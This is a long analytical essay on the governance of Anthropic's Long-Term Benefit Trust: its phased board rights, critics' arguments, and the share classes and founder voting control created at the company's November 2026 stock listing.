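Stein-Perlman obtained the charter weeks later, and it weakened parts of this case. The percentages had been on file with Delaware all along, which makes it less likely that they were being hidden because they were embarrassing. Amazon and Google turned out to have no votes. Stein-Perlman called what he found a small positive update. He thought the threshold "pretty low" until November 2025, but after trying to work out who held which shares, he tentatively described it as "super reasonable".

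His point about deterrence did not depend on the percentages alone, so it still held, as did his concern about the Trust Agreement. In his June 2024 article, he expected most of the stockholders' power over the Trust to come from that agreement, especially from the clause that lets Anthropic and some groups of stockholders enforce the Trust.

A stockholder who enforces the Trust asks a court to make the trustees follow its existing terms, whereas an amendment changes those terms. Stockholders must also have held their shares for some time before they can enforce the Trust, so enforcement is of little use to a raider who wants to buy shares, force a change and sell at a profit.

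The clause could still lead to lawsuits over the trustees' duty to combine profit with the mission. A commenter on the forum copy of Stein-Perlman's article on the charter wondered whether that duty obliges the trustees to make sure Anthropic turns a profit. If it does, stockholders could sue trustees whose directors kept a lucrative model off the market. The stockholders would probably find it hard to win, but the threat of a lawsuit might make trustees cautious.

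Other replies questioned whether better documents would settle much. One commenter under the "powerless" article argued that few boards are effective and outsiders can rarely tell which ones are, so people should expect little of an unusual structure until they see strong evidence. Another distinguished structures that are weak by design from those that fail in practice, and wanted prizes for better governance proposals and trials of them in organisations where less was at stake. Stein-Perlman's argument was about the design, whereas the Trust's late appointments are better evidence for the first commenter's doubt about how well boards work in practice.

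### The case for a kill switch

In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) reported on a paper by Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard. They write that a supermajority of investors can terminate the Trust and remove the directors it appointed. Fried calls this power a kill switch and thinks the structure's main strength is that it would restrain the trustees. He expects them to back off if investors strongly oppose their plans.

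Fried and Reiter's main cautionary example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and American state pension funds sold Unilever shares. The next year Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned and the directors who had worried about safety left.

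Two cases can show that guardians who cannot easily be removed may damage their own cause, but not that removable guardians do better. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's version had not yet been tested. Fried and Stein-Perlman describe the same effect on trustees, but Fried values it because trustees can make mistakes, while Stein-Perlman worries about it because stockholders may object most when the trustees are right.

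Outside investors probably could not have used the kill switch alone, because they needed the founders' approval for one method and, most likely, at least some founders' votes for the other. If the trustees had angered investors by delaying a product launch that the founders also wanted to delay, the Trust would have been fairly safe.

An attempt by Trust-elected directors to dismiss Dario Amodei would have been much more dangerous for the Trust, because it could have united the founders and investors against the trustees. Delaware law lets stockholders act by written consent without a meeting unless the charter forbids it, so the limited number of large holders in a private company could have acted quickly. If the Trust Agreement allowed stockholders to install new trustees, those trustees could then have replaced the directors responsible with others who would reinstate him.

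## What replaced the schedule at the stock market listing

The phase-in was already complete when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. The Trust had held the right to elect a majority of the board for two years, so the listing gave it no extra seat. The terms of that right no longer included dates or funding totals. The bigger change was in who elects the other directors, because preferred investors lost their reserved seat and the co-founders gained 50.1% of the votes on most questions put to stockholders.

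### From the first draft to the first trading day

The founders' special share was added late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of Anthropic's seven draft prospectuses, found that the first confidential draft had no such share and gave only the Trust special power over the board. By 24 September Anthropic was asking its existing stockholders to approve the share. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* cited a report that the company had copied the plan from Palantir, a data analysis firm whose founders hold a similar block of votes.

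Anthropic filed its public registration statement on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Libnanews, which read the final prospectus. That date fits October press forecasts of a listing in the week before Thanksgiving.

The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Class T directors as "a majority of the authorized members of our board". The 2023 schedule instead specified a number of seats, rising from one of five to three of five. On the board of seven, a majority is four. If the charter follows the cover's wording, the Trust would have at least five seats on a board of nine, so the other stockholders could not reduce it to a minority by adding seats of their own. A vacancy could still leave the Trust's directors without a majority of votes, as Kreps's departure did.

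### Five classes of common stock

| Class | Main holders | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | General stockholder matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Electing and removing Class T directors | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
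| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A limited list of matters | None |

General stockholder matters include the election of every director outside the Trust's seats.

Only Class A and Class N stock gives its owners a share of the company's value. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists Google and Amazon among the holders of Class N, which has no vote. Both companies also had no vote before the listing, though they had invested billions.

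Class E is the oddest of the five because, according to thezvi, an employee's votes in it depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, but an early employee who had pledged a large stake would have far more votes than hundreds of recent recruits.

### The end of the investors' seat

A startup's preferred stock normally converts into common stock when the company lists. All five classes on the prospectus cover are common stock, so no preferred holders remain to elect the director whom investors had chosen since 2023. Venture investors' contractual approval rights usually end at a listing too.

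The Trust does not control three of the seven seats. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which carried Reuters' account of a draft filing in late September, reported that Class F and Class A stockholders would elect Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third person not named in the draft. Yasmin Razavi, the investors' director until then, could have taken the third seat, but anyone in it would now depend on the founders' votes.

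| Seats on the board of seven | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4 | 4 |
| Common holders | 2 | – |
| Voting preferred holders | 1 | – |
| Class F and Class A together | – | 3 |

Class F has just over half the votes in those three elections. The founders can therefore fill all three seats unless the charter provides for cumulative voting, which lets a minority concentrate its votes on one candidate. Under the old charter, they could dominate the elections for the common seats but not for the investors' seat.

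### How the founders direct half the votes

Founder LLC has seven members: the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how the company casts its Class F share, regardless of stake. Four votes are ordinarily enough, though some decisions need more, Libnanews reports. The Amodeis therefore need the votes of at least two other members. Benjamin Mann is not a member and has no part in the 50.1%, an absence noted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. He has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the prospectus describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder".

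Class F carries a percentage of the votes and not a fixed number. If A is the number of Class A votes, the number of Class F votes is:

F = A × 0.501 / 0.499

Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei kept about 237 million Class A shares after the offering, or 3.2% of the class, so a realistic value for A is roughly 7.5 billion. The second column below shows what happens if Anthropic then issues another 500 million shares.

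| | 7.5 billion Class A shares | 8 billion Class A shares |
|---|---|---|
| Class A votes | 7.500 billion | 8.000 billion |
| Class F votes | 7.530 billion | 8.032 billion |
| Class F's share of the total | 50.1% | 50.1% |

If the charter had fixed Class F at 7.530 billion votes, the new issue would have cut its share to 48.5% and ended the founders' majority. Because the number of votes isn't fixed, Anthropic can sell shares or pay for acquisitions with them indefinitely without reducing the founders' share of the vote.

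The block's 50.1% is its share of all outstanding votes. Many small stockholders never vote, so its share of the votes cast at a meeting is larger. If holders of 6 billion of the 7.5 billion Class A shares voted, Class F would have 55.7% of the votes cast.

The founders also vote their own Class A shares, and may vote them differently from the Class F share. Financial Express reports that each founder's personal holding is 1.6% of total voting power after the offering. The seven holdings total about 11%, so the founders have roughly 61% of the general vote when they all agree.

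If no majority forms inside Founder LLC, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes cast, subject to a quorum. For example, if the founders are deadlocked and Class A holders favour a proposal by 60% to 40%, Class F also divides 60 to 40 and the proposal passes. The Legal 500's lawyer would not have thought of letting the public decide in this way. Deadlocks will be rare while all seven members remain, because a yes-or-no vote can then tie only if someone abstains, but six members could split evenly.

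As founders leave, fewer people direct the block. With five members left, three would control it, and with three left, two would. If the last three included both Amodeis, the siblings could cast 50.1% of the vote by themselves on any matter that needed only a majority of the members.

### How Class F ends

The founders' block has no expiry date and ends mainly through departures. A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to The Straits Times. The newspaper does not address whether donated shares count as sold, which would matter a good deal because the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

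A 450-day transition begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. When it ends, Anthropic redeems the Class F share without payment. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds that the Class E shares are redeemed at the same time, also without payment. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

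If a departure on 1 January 2030 left only two founders, the 90 days would end around the start of April 2030 and Class F would last until late June 2031. If the usual voting rule applied throughout, those two would direct half the general vote for almost 18 months after the departure, as long as they agreed.

The Straits Times describes the trigger as two or fewer co-founders "or their successors" remaining. If successors count towards the minimum of three, Founder LLC could preserve Class F by admitting new members, even after most of the original seven have gone. Libnanews and International Business Times Australia mention only founders.

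After Class F ends, Class A holders alone elect the three directors outside the Trust's majority and decide general questions. Investors then regain the ability to choose directors, with three seats instead of the one they once had. The Trust keeps its appointment rights as long as the Class T share exists. thezvi writes that the Trust will "run Anthropic" at that point. This overstates the Trust's power, because the trustees still could not give directors orders, but the Trust would no longer share power over the board with a founders' block.

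KSL reported that once Class F is gone, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Staggered terms were once a common way to slow hostile takeovers, but many large American companies now elect every director each year. While the Trust elects four of seven directors, staggering adds little protection against a takeover, since someone who bought every Class A share could still fill only three seats. If Class T were gone too, staggering would matter, because a buyer could replace only two or three directors at one annual meeting and would need a second meeting to reach four.

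The stagger could also limit the Trust itself, because Delaware's default rule lets stockholders remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. The Trust would keep its power to dismiss a director whose judgement it no longer trusts only if the charter makes an exception for Class T.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the Trust

Before the listing, stockholders needed very large majorities to change the Trust's powers, and investors held a substantial part of the vote. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic refers readers to a later section, "Description of Capital Stock", for the new conditions. Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment, separate from those for Class F, but does not list them.

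thezvi drew a blunt conclusion from the full text: the founders, "with the employees", can overrule the Trust. "Overrule" cannot mean reversing a board decision. If the Trust-elected directors voted to hold back a model, no stockholder vote would release it. The founders and employees would have to take away or change the Trust's powers first, and then replace the directors.

The vote shares give his reading some support. The founders have about 61% of the general vote, so if a simple majority could strip the Trust of its powers, they would not need the employees. Either the required vote is higher than 61%, or the employees must approve separately. Class E looks designed to give them that separate approval, since its holders vote only on limited matters, receive no money from it and lose it when Class F ends. In the October filing, Anthropic planned to create Class E on completion of the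 offering. The November amendment moved this to immediately before completion, when Anthropic would also issue the Class F share. The change makes sense if the two classes act together, although lawyers adjust such timings for many reasons.

The Trust can still block a charter amendment that weakens its share, because Delaware law gives it a separate vote, so an override without the trustees' consent would need another route. The charter could make the Class T share lapse or convert after a specified vote, which would apply the charter's existing terms rather than amend them, or the Trust Agreement could let others replace the trustees. KSL reported that Anthropic's filing provides for the share's disappearance in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

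thezvi is probably right that founders and employees have a joint role. It is harder to judge from the share terms alone whether their votes are enough without Class A holders, and the answer matters greatly to investors. If the two groups can act alone, the listing moved the power to discipline the trustees from a coalition that included investors to founders and employees. Trustees who wanted to slow Anthropic down would then have less to fear from investors and more to fear from the company's executives, at least if those executives had employees' support.

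Class E votes depend on charitable pledges, so the employees who have promised to give away the most stock would have the most say. They may care more about the mission than a typical stockholder does. Many would also have worked under the founders for years, and their loyalty to the founders could conflict with their loyalty to the mission in a dispute over dismissing Dario Amodei.

An override that required both classes could not continue unchanged once those classes were redeemed. Unless the charter provides a substitute, the Trust would become harder to remove at the same time as it stopped sharing power with the founders.

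### One unusual seat

thezvi also noted that one of the Class T seats is "trickier" than the others. Anthropic's own wording leaves room for an exception, since the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. Reuters' account of the September draft, on the other hand, simply gives the Trust four directors.

The Trust has a majority of only one seat, so even a small restriction could matter. To take an invented example, suppose the charter required the founders to agree to whoever filled the fourth seat. The Trust would fill three seats freely, the founders would in practice fill three, and the last would go to someone acceptable to both or stay empty. The Trust would still formally have a majority, but it could not count on four directors of its own choosing in a dispute with the founders. If the exception concerned only a professional qualification or the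 timing of an election, it would hardly affect the balance.

### "Controlled company" status

Nasdaq calls a company "controlled" if one person, group or company holds more than half the voting power for electing directors, and it exempts such companies from several governance rules. Anthropic's controlled status comes from the Trust's right to elect most of the board, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, relaying CNBC, and KSL both report. The Legal 500's lawyer thought Anthropic had timed the issue of the Class F share to secure the status from the first day of trading. But Class F has a majority only in the elections for the other three seats, and Anthropic planned to issue it immediately before the offering's completion, which normally comes a day or so after trading begins.

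Nasdaq requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts controlled companies from this rule. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on its nominating and corporate governance committee. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic, has thus given the company a legal basis for seating an executive and major stockholder on the committee that normally proposes directors. The trustees still choose the Class T directors, so her role probably matters most for the other three seats.

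### The prospectus's warnings to investors

Protos quotes Anthropic's warning to buyers that Class A investors cannot change the outcome of a stockholder vote or a director election "regardless of how they vote". That is true as long as a majority of the founders agree. If the founders deadlock, Class A holders decide how the Class F votes divide, and once Class F ends, Class A holders elect three directors on their own.

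The company also warned that its structure could make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger or a tender offer (a public offer to buy stockholders' shares), or to remove directors, according to UA.News. Investors often gain from takeovers because bidders usually pay more than the market price. Anthropic said its governance has no direct precedent among public companies, so investors have no record for estimating how much these restrictions will cost them.

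Its account of conflicting interests covered the founders as well as the trustees. The Trust, Founder LLC and individual co-founders may have interests that differ from those of other stockholders, and the founders would not lose special votes if their economic stake shrank. A founder who sold or gave away most of their shares could keep an equal say over the Class F votes, as long as their remaining shares stayed above the minimum for membership.

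Anthropic warned in its filing, quoted by The Straits Times, that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Companies that put a mission first often promise that patient investors will do well in the end, but Anthropic included the long term in its warning and so did not make that promise.

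## The criticism that investors kept control in the formative years

People who bought Anthropic's shares on Nasdaq got very little say in the company. One criticism of the years before the listing is that investors had too much say, and the Trust too little, while Anthropic was choosing its backers, its suppliers and its safety rules. The argument goes like this:

1. A company's early years fix choices that are hard to reverse.
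2. In Anthropic's early years, investors controlled the board.
3. A mission body that elects only a minority of directors cannot check the board.
4. The phase-in therefore kept the safeguard out of use when Anthropic most needed it.

This criticism combines points that several people have made separately, some of them about other matters. No single critic seems to have made the whole argument.

### The critics

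Zach Stein-Perlman comes closest to making this criticism in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He wrote that the Trust exists to act against "massively incentivized stakeholders", and he thought this so hard that the Trust Agreement could leave the trustees without practical power even if its drafters meant well. After OpenAI's crisis, he also thought it dangerous to assume that real power in an AI company matches its governing documents. However, his main worry was that stockholders could override the Trust, not that its seats came too late.

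Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute made the economic part of the case in TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. He said that Anthropic's "overwhelming priority" was to keep up at the frontier, which takes capital. He thought its structure was better than OpenAI's, but that no corporate structure was adequate for governing AI, a job he thought belonged to governments. The same article quotes Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman. Writing in The Economist about private AI companies in general, they said that self-regulation would prove unenforceable under "immense profit incentives".

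Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of complaints about Anthropic's conduct in 2026, which thezvi reproduces. One complaint is that the company's revised safety policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The list doesn't mention the Trust.

When Zachary Robinson left the Trust in January 2026, he used the phrase "these formative years" in a statement that Anthropic published. Robinson, a trustee since 2023, is not a critic and said he admired the leadership's commitment to safety.

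Some people worry about the power of those other than investors. *What should I say publicly about accountability of frontier*, by a business ethics professor, expressed the fear that founder control would overtake the Trust when Anthropic listed. Jesse Fried of Harvard thinks mission guardians can easily have too much power.

### Who controlled the board

Investors never elected most of the directors during the phase-in. They had elected two of the four directors in office after the Series C, and only one after May 2024. One of the original two, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, was not a typical advocate for investors' financial returns.

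The other two directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei. The 2023 charter probably already gave Dario, as chief executive, a tie-breaking vote. If so, the two could outvote their two colleagues on ordinary proposals until Reed Hastings became the fifth director in May 2025. Investors also could not easily remove them from the board, because common stockholders, probably led by the founders, elected at least one of the two.

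Investors' leverage in board votes was greatest after Hastings joined. Two directors were founders, two were elected by the Trust, and one, Yasmin Razavi, represented investors. If the founders and the Trust-elected directors disagreed, she would cast the deciding vote. This lasted until February 2026 only because the Trust had not filled its third seat.

It is therefore more accurate to say that founders controlled Anthropic, with approval rights for investors, than that investors controlled it. Investors may not have had even those rights from the start, since the 61% rule was added to the charter only after September 2023.

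The correction makes this a dispute about the founders' power rather than the investors'. Anthropic's filing, as KSL quotes it, calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". People who accept that description will see little harm in a few years of founder control, but those who think founders need independent supervision can still object to the phase-in.

That complaint continued after the phase-in. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's summary of the listing documents, reports that the Trust elects three directors and nominates a seventh. The seventh can join or leave the board only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to the summary. This is presumably the Class T seat that thezvi called "trickier". If the summary is right,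 the Trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors, and the founders have a say over the seventh, who could break a tie between those three and the other three.

### Influence without seats

Critics can reply that investors did not need a board majority to keep control. Some had contractual approval rights, Amazon and Google could consult management, and any investor could decline to fund the next model. A board that believes it must train leading models therefore has to keep its investors reasonably content.

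In November 2023, while OpenAI was in crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers contacted its general counsel, Brian Israel, to ask whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not. One reason, he told TIME, was that Trust-elected directors also owe duties to stockholders. TIME inferred that these directors would in practice face much the same incentives as the other directors.

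Participants in a forum discussion in late 2025 disputed that inference. One pointed out that all directors have the same duties, but those elected by the Trust probably have a very different financial stake from the chief executive's. Another agreed that TIME had understated the Trust's formal power, but thought that reassuring investors did harm anyway, because an institution's power depends partly on what people believe about it, and Anthropic's investors had been hearing that the Trust could do little.

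The critics' best argument that investors had influence is that Anthropic needed their money and chips, but this weakens the critics' case against the schedule. A majority of three Trust-elected directors would have had less to gain from growth, but they would have needed the same money and chips. They could have refused Amazon's investment in 2023, but Anthropic would then have had to find the money elsewhere or train smaller models.

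The founders also wanted growth for their own reasons. In his October 2026 reply to Calvin, which thezvi reprints, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic could push the industry towards better safety much more effectively from the frontier, and that this had been the company's strategy for many years. When founders and investors both want larger models, observers can't tell from the company's behaviour which of them was in charge.

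### Decisions taken before the majority

Several important decisions can be dated and set against the board of the time. The 2026 figures assume that the Trust chose Chris Liddell.

| Decision | Trust-elected directors in office | Public evidence of the Trust's part |
|---|---|---|
| First Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | 0 of 4 | None |
| Large investments by Amazon and Google, from autumn 2023 | 0 of 4 | None |
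| Revised Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | 3 of 6, or 2 of 5 if the board voted before Liddell joined | A practice of consulting the trustees, but no record of their advice |
| Limited release of Mythos models, February to June 2026 | 3 of 6 for most of the period | None |

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, included a pledge to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic made the pledge when the board had no Trust-elected directors and dropped it when the board had two or three. Nobody has published the board's vote, so the timing does not show that Trust-elected directors wanted a weaker policy. But it does count against the view that the danger lay in the early board.

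The pledge also lasted less than two and a half years. Safety policies are evidently among the early choices a company can reverse, and an early Trust majority could have protected the pledge only if it had still been a majority in 2026.

Amazon's and Google's investments fit the critics' first premise better, because both companies also supplied computing. By October 2026 Anthropic owed around $450 billion under cloud agreements running for seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal summary quoted by thezvi. Google's share is $111 billion and Amazon's is $110 billion, so these two early backers account for almost half. Most of the agreements are noncancelable, so a later board can't simply walk away from them.

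However, Anthropic seems to have signed much of this after the phase-in finished. Calvin's list covers roughly the past year and includes $500 billion of computing deals. By then the Trust had held the right to elect a majority for about a year or more. The early investments made heavy reliance on these suppliers likely, but the largest commitments known so far came later.

The 2023 investments, at least, carried no voting rights. Anthropic had to notify the trustees of some major actions, but neither Anthropic nor the trustees have disclosed whether those actions included the investments.

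The revised policy took effect on 24 February 2026, seven weeks before Trust-elected directors became a majority. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei defended the change to Calvin as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi's summary of the reply.

The trustees probably had some involvement in the revision. A participant who defended Anthropic's governance in the 2025 forum discussion wrote that the company consults the Trust on changes to the policy. The trustees also receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before a release. Kahn describes them as advising management on major decisions, especially on AI's risks. None of the three trustees then serving has publicly explained what advice, if any, they gave on the revision.

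If the board voted after Liddell joined on 13 February, the three Trust-elected directors could not have stopped the revision if the other three supported it, because Dario Amodei had a second vote. Four Trust-elected directors could have stopped it, but there is no evidence that any of the three wanted to. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reported that Hastings said on joining that he believed in Anthropic's approach to AI development, but new directors usually say similar things.

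In the same month as the revision, Anthropic had a new class of models, called Mythos, which it kept from general release until June while it built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to selected partners working on cyberdefence. Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that this probably lost the company much of a lead of several months over its competitors. Trust-elected directors were a majority for only 38 days of the delay. Amodei was describing his own company, and the trustees may have pressed for the delay in private. But if his account is accurate, Anthropic accepted a large commercial cost for safety without needing a Trust majority to impose one.

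### Anthropic's reasons for phasing in the Trust

In September 2023, Anthropic defended the gradual schedule by arguing that an experiment needs room for correction, that young companies work best with few parties, and that a company's effects on society grow as it matures.

Being able to correct mistakes in the Trust's design was a reasonable concern. Noah Feldman, the Harvard law professor who had advised the company, told TIME that to his knowledge nobody had tried anything exactly like it. But Anthropic had already included the stockholders' failsafe to deal with mistakes, so investors had protection against a badly designed Trust whether or not it had a board majority.

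A long phase-in is also a poor way to test Trust control. Until April 2026, Anthropic could learn how trustees recruit directors and obtain information, but not how a board with a Trust-elected majority behaves. The best answer to this objection is that a board crisis can unfold before stockholders have time to respond. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within five days, and a stockholder vote to amend the Trust might have come too late to stop something similar at Anthropic. That risk justifies a trial period in which the Trust has limited power, but it doesn't explain why the period should last up to four years.

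Fried gives a more concrete argument for simple governance than Anthropic did. He told Gioino that a founder and investors can ordinarily decide between themselves, but at Anthropic they also need support from the Trust or its directors, which can "throw sand in the gears" in a fast-moving business.

Anthropic was still a young company in 2023, but it was no longer a simple one. By December it had about 300 employees, and TheWrap reported that it worked with 70% of the largest American banks and insurance companies. The charter amendment that created the Trust's stock also gave later investors a new board seat, so the company was adding parties even as it argued for having few. The Trust was already one of those parties, so giving it a second and third seat would have changed who could win a vote without adding anyone new to the negotiation.

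Anthropic's point about scale has held up best. Its models mattered far more in 2026 than in 2023, and the Trust gained its right to a majority 15 months before Anthropic had the Mythos models. The objection is that supervision that begins only once a company has large effects will come after it has hired its managers, signed its contracts and formed its habits. Those 15 months would have partly answered this objection if the Trust had used them.

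Anthropic probably also phased in the Trust's power to help raise money, although it did not give this as a reason. Morley and colleagues wrote that the company wanted a structure that committed it to safety while allowing profits for investors. "Stability is a key," Gillian Hadfield told TheWrap after speaking with Anthropic about the Trust. Investors who would have objected to an untested body taking control immediately could more easily accept one that would take control some years later.

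### A slow schedule or a slow Trust

This criticism tends to conflate two delays. From May 2023 to November 2024, about 18 months, the charter did not allow the Trust to elect a majority of the board. For the next 17 months the charter allowed it, but the Trust did not do so. The founders and investors who agreed to the charter are responsible for the first delay. The trustees are at least partly responsible for the second, as perhaps is whoever could have enlarged the board sooner.

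The schedule restricted the Trust much less than its dates suggest. Between May 2023 and April 2026, the Trust had filled all the seats it was entitled to only during some weeks in mid-2024, after Jay Kreps joined and before the right to a second seat began. The rest of the time, it could have elected at least one more director. If the trustees had worked at the same pace, a faster schedule would have added at most one director during those weeks, and probably none. But an earlier right to a majority might have made them start looking sooner or look for several people at once.

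Critics can blame the schedule for the Trust's weakness when Anthropic wrote its first safety policy and accepted Amazon's investment, but not for its weakness in February 2026, when the Trust had held the right to elect a majority for 15 months.

Anthropic's defender in the forum discussion denied that the appointments were late. The charter sets dates on which the Trust may elect directors but no deadlines for doing so, and this person thought a few months' wait for the right candidate was fine. The waits actually ran from ten months to well over a year. Another participant imagined a trust that keeps a list of people it could appoint in an emergency while it waits for a better candidate to sell shares in a competitor or finish a cooling-off period after a government job. Such a trust could leave a seat empty without losing the ability to fill it quickly.

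This has some merit, but a reserve works only if the trustees hear about a decision in time and have a seat for the new director. From May 2025 until the board grew, they would have had to remove a founder to free one. It is also unknown whether they had such a list.

The trustees have not complained about the pace. When Kanika Bahl left in January 2026, she said in a statement Anthropic published that she had been impressed by how seriously its leadership took safety. Farewell messages on company websites are usually friendly, so this is weak evidence that she was satisfied with the Trust's influence.

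### Other ways to arrange it

A board majority from the start would have given the Trust formal control over every decision in the table. But the trustees took a year to find their first director, so a right to three seats in 2023 might have left all three empty. The board would then have consisted of the two founders and any directors the investors managed to keep.

Control from the beginning also has a discouraging precedent. OpenAI's nonprofit directors had full authority over its business in 2023. After they dismissed Altman, nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision. A majority of seats is evidently not enough to check a chief executive if the staff will leave too. According to Gioino, Fried and Reiter observed that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI to start their own companies, chose not to install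 mission guardians at all.

Tying the Trust's majority to dangerous capabilities would have answered the complaint that money is a poor measure of risk, but it might also have delayed the majority. Anthropic first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to a model in May 2025, six months after the funding milestone had given the Trust its third seat. If the charter had waited for a model that Anthropic would not release generally, the Trust might not have gained the right to elect a majority until Mythos, in February 2026. A lower threshold would have been reached sooner, but the charter's drafters would have had to guess in 2023 where to set it.

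From 2023, Anthropic could have let the trustees veto a short list of actions, such as weakening the safety policy or releasing a model above some level of risk. Investors often have such vetoes, but the Trust got only advance notice. Because a veto doesn't require finding directors, it would have applied to the February 2026 revision even with board seats empty, though the trustees might well have approved the revision.

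It would also have drawn on the Trust's expertise at the right time. In a comment that Kingston quotes, Stein-Perlman called two of the original trustees "the two AI safety experts", evidently meaning Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano. Both had left the Trust by the end of April 2024, before it elected anyone to the board.

OpenAI has had a version of this since its 2025 restructuring. Its foundation's safety committee can veto safety decisions, but Fried doubts that the arrangement constrains much, because Altman chose the current board and nearly every foundation director also sits on it. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its directors, so this doubt applies less to them. But they would have been short of time, because they have other full-time jobs and a veto over model releases can require a decision within days, on technical evidence that the company itself supplies. A veto also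 cannot make a reluctant management do something, such as run a further test.

A critic in the 2025 discussion wanted changes unrelated to board seats: a full-time trustee, employees who answer to the Trust, and an alignment researcher who reports to the trustees and whom Anthropic cannot dismiss. The critic also wanted Dario Amodei to tell staff that he would not manoeuvre against the board if it tried to remove him, since their loyalty is a large part of his power. The trustees' agreement with Anthropic already lets them ask for resources, so they could have requested staff in 2023, before they had elected any directors. Neither the trustees nor the company has disclosed whether they did.
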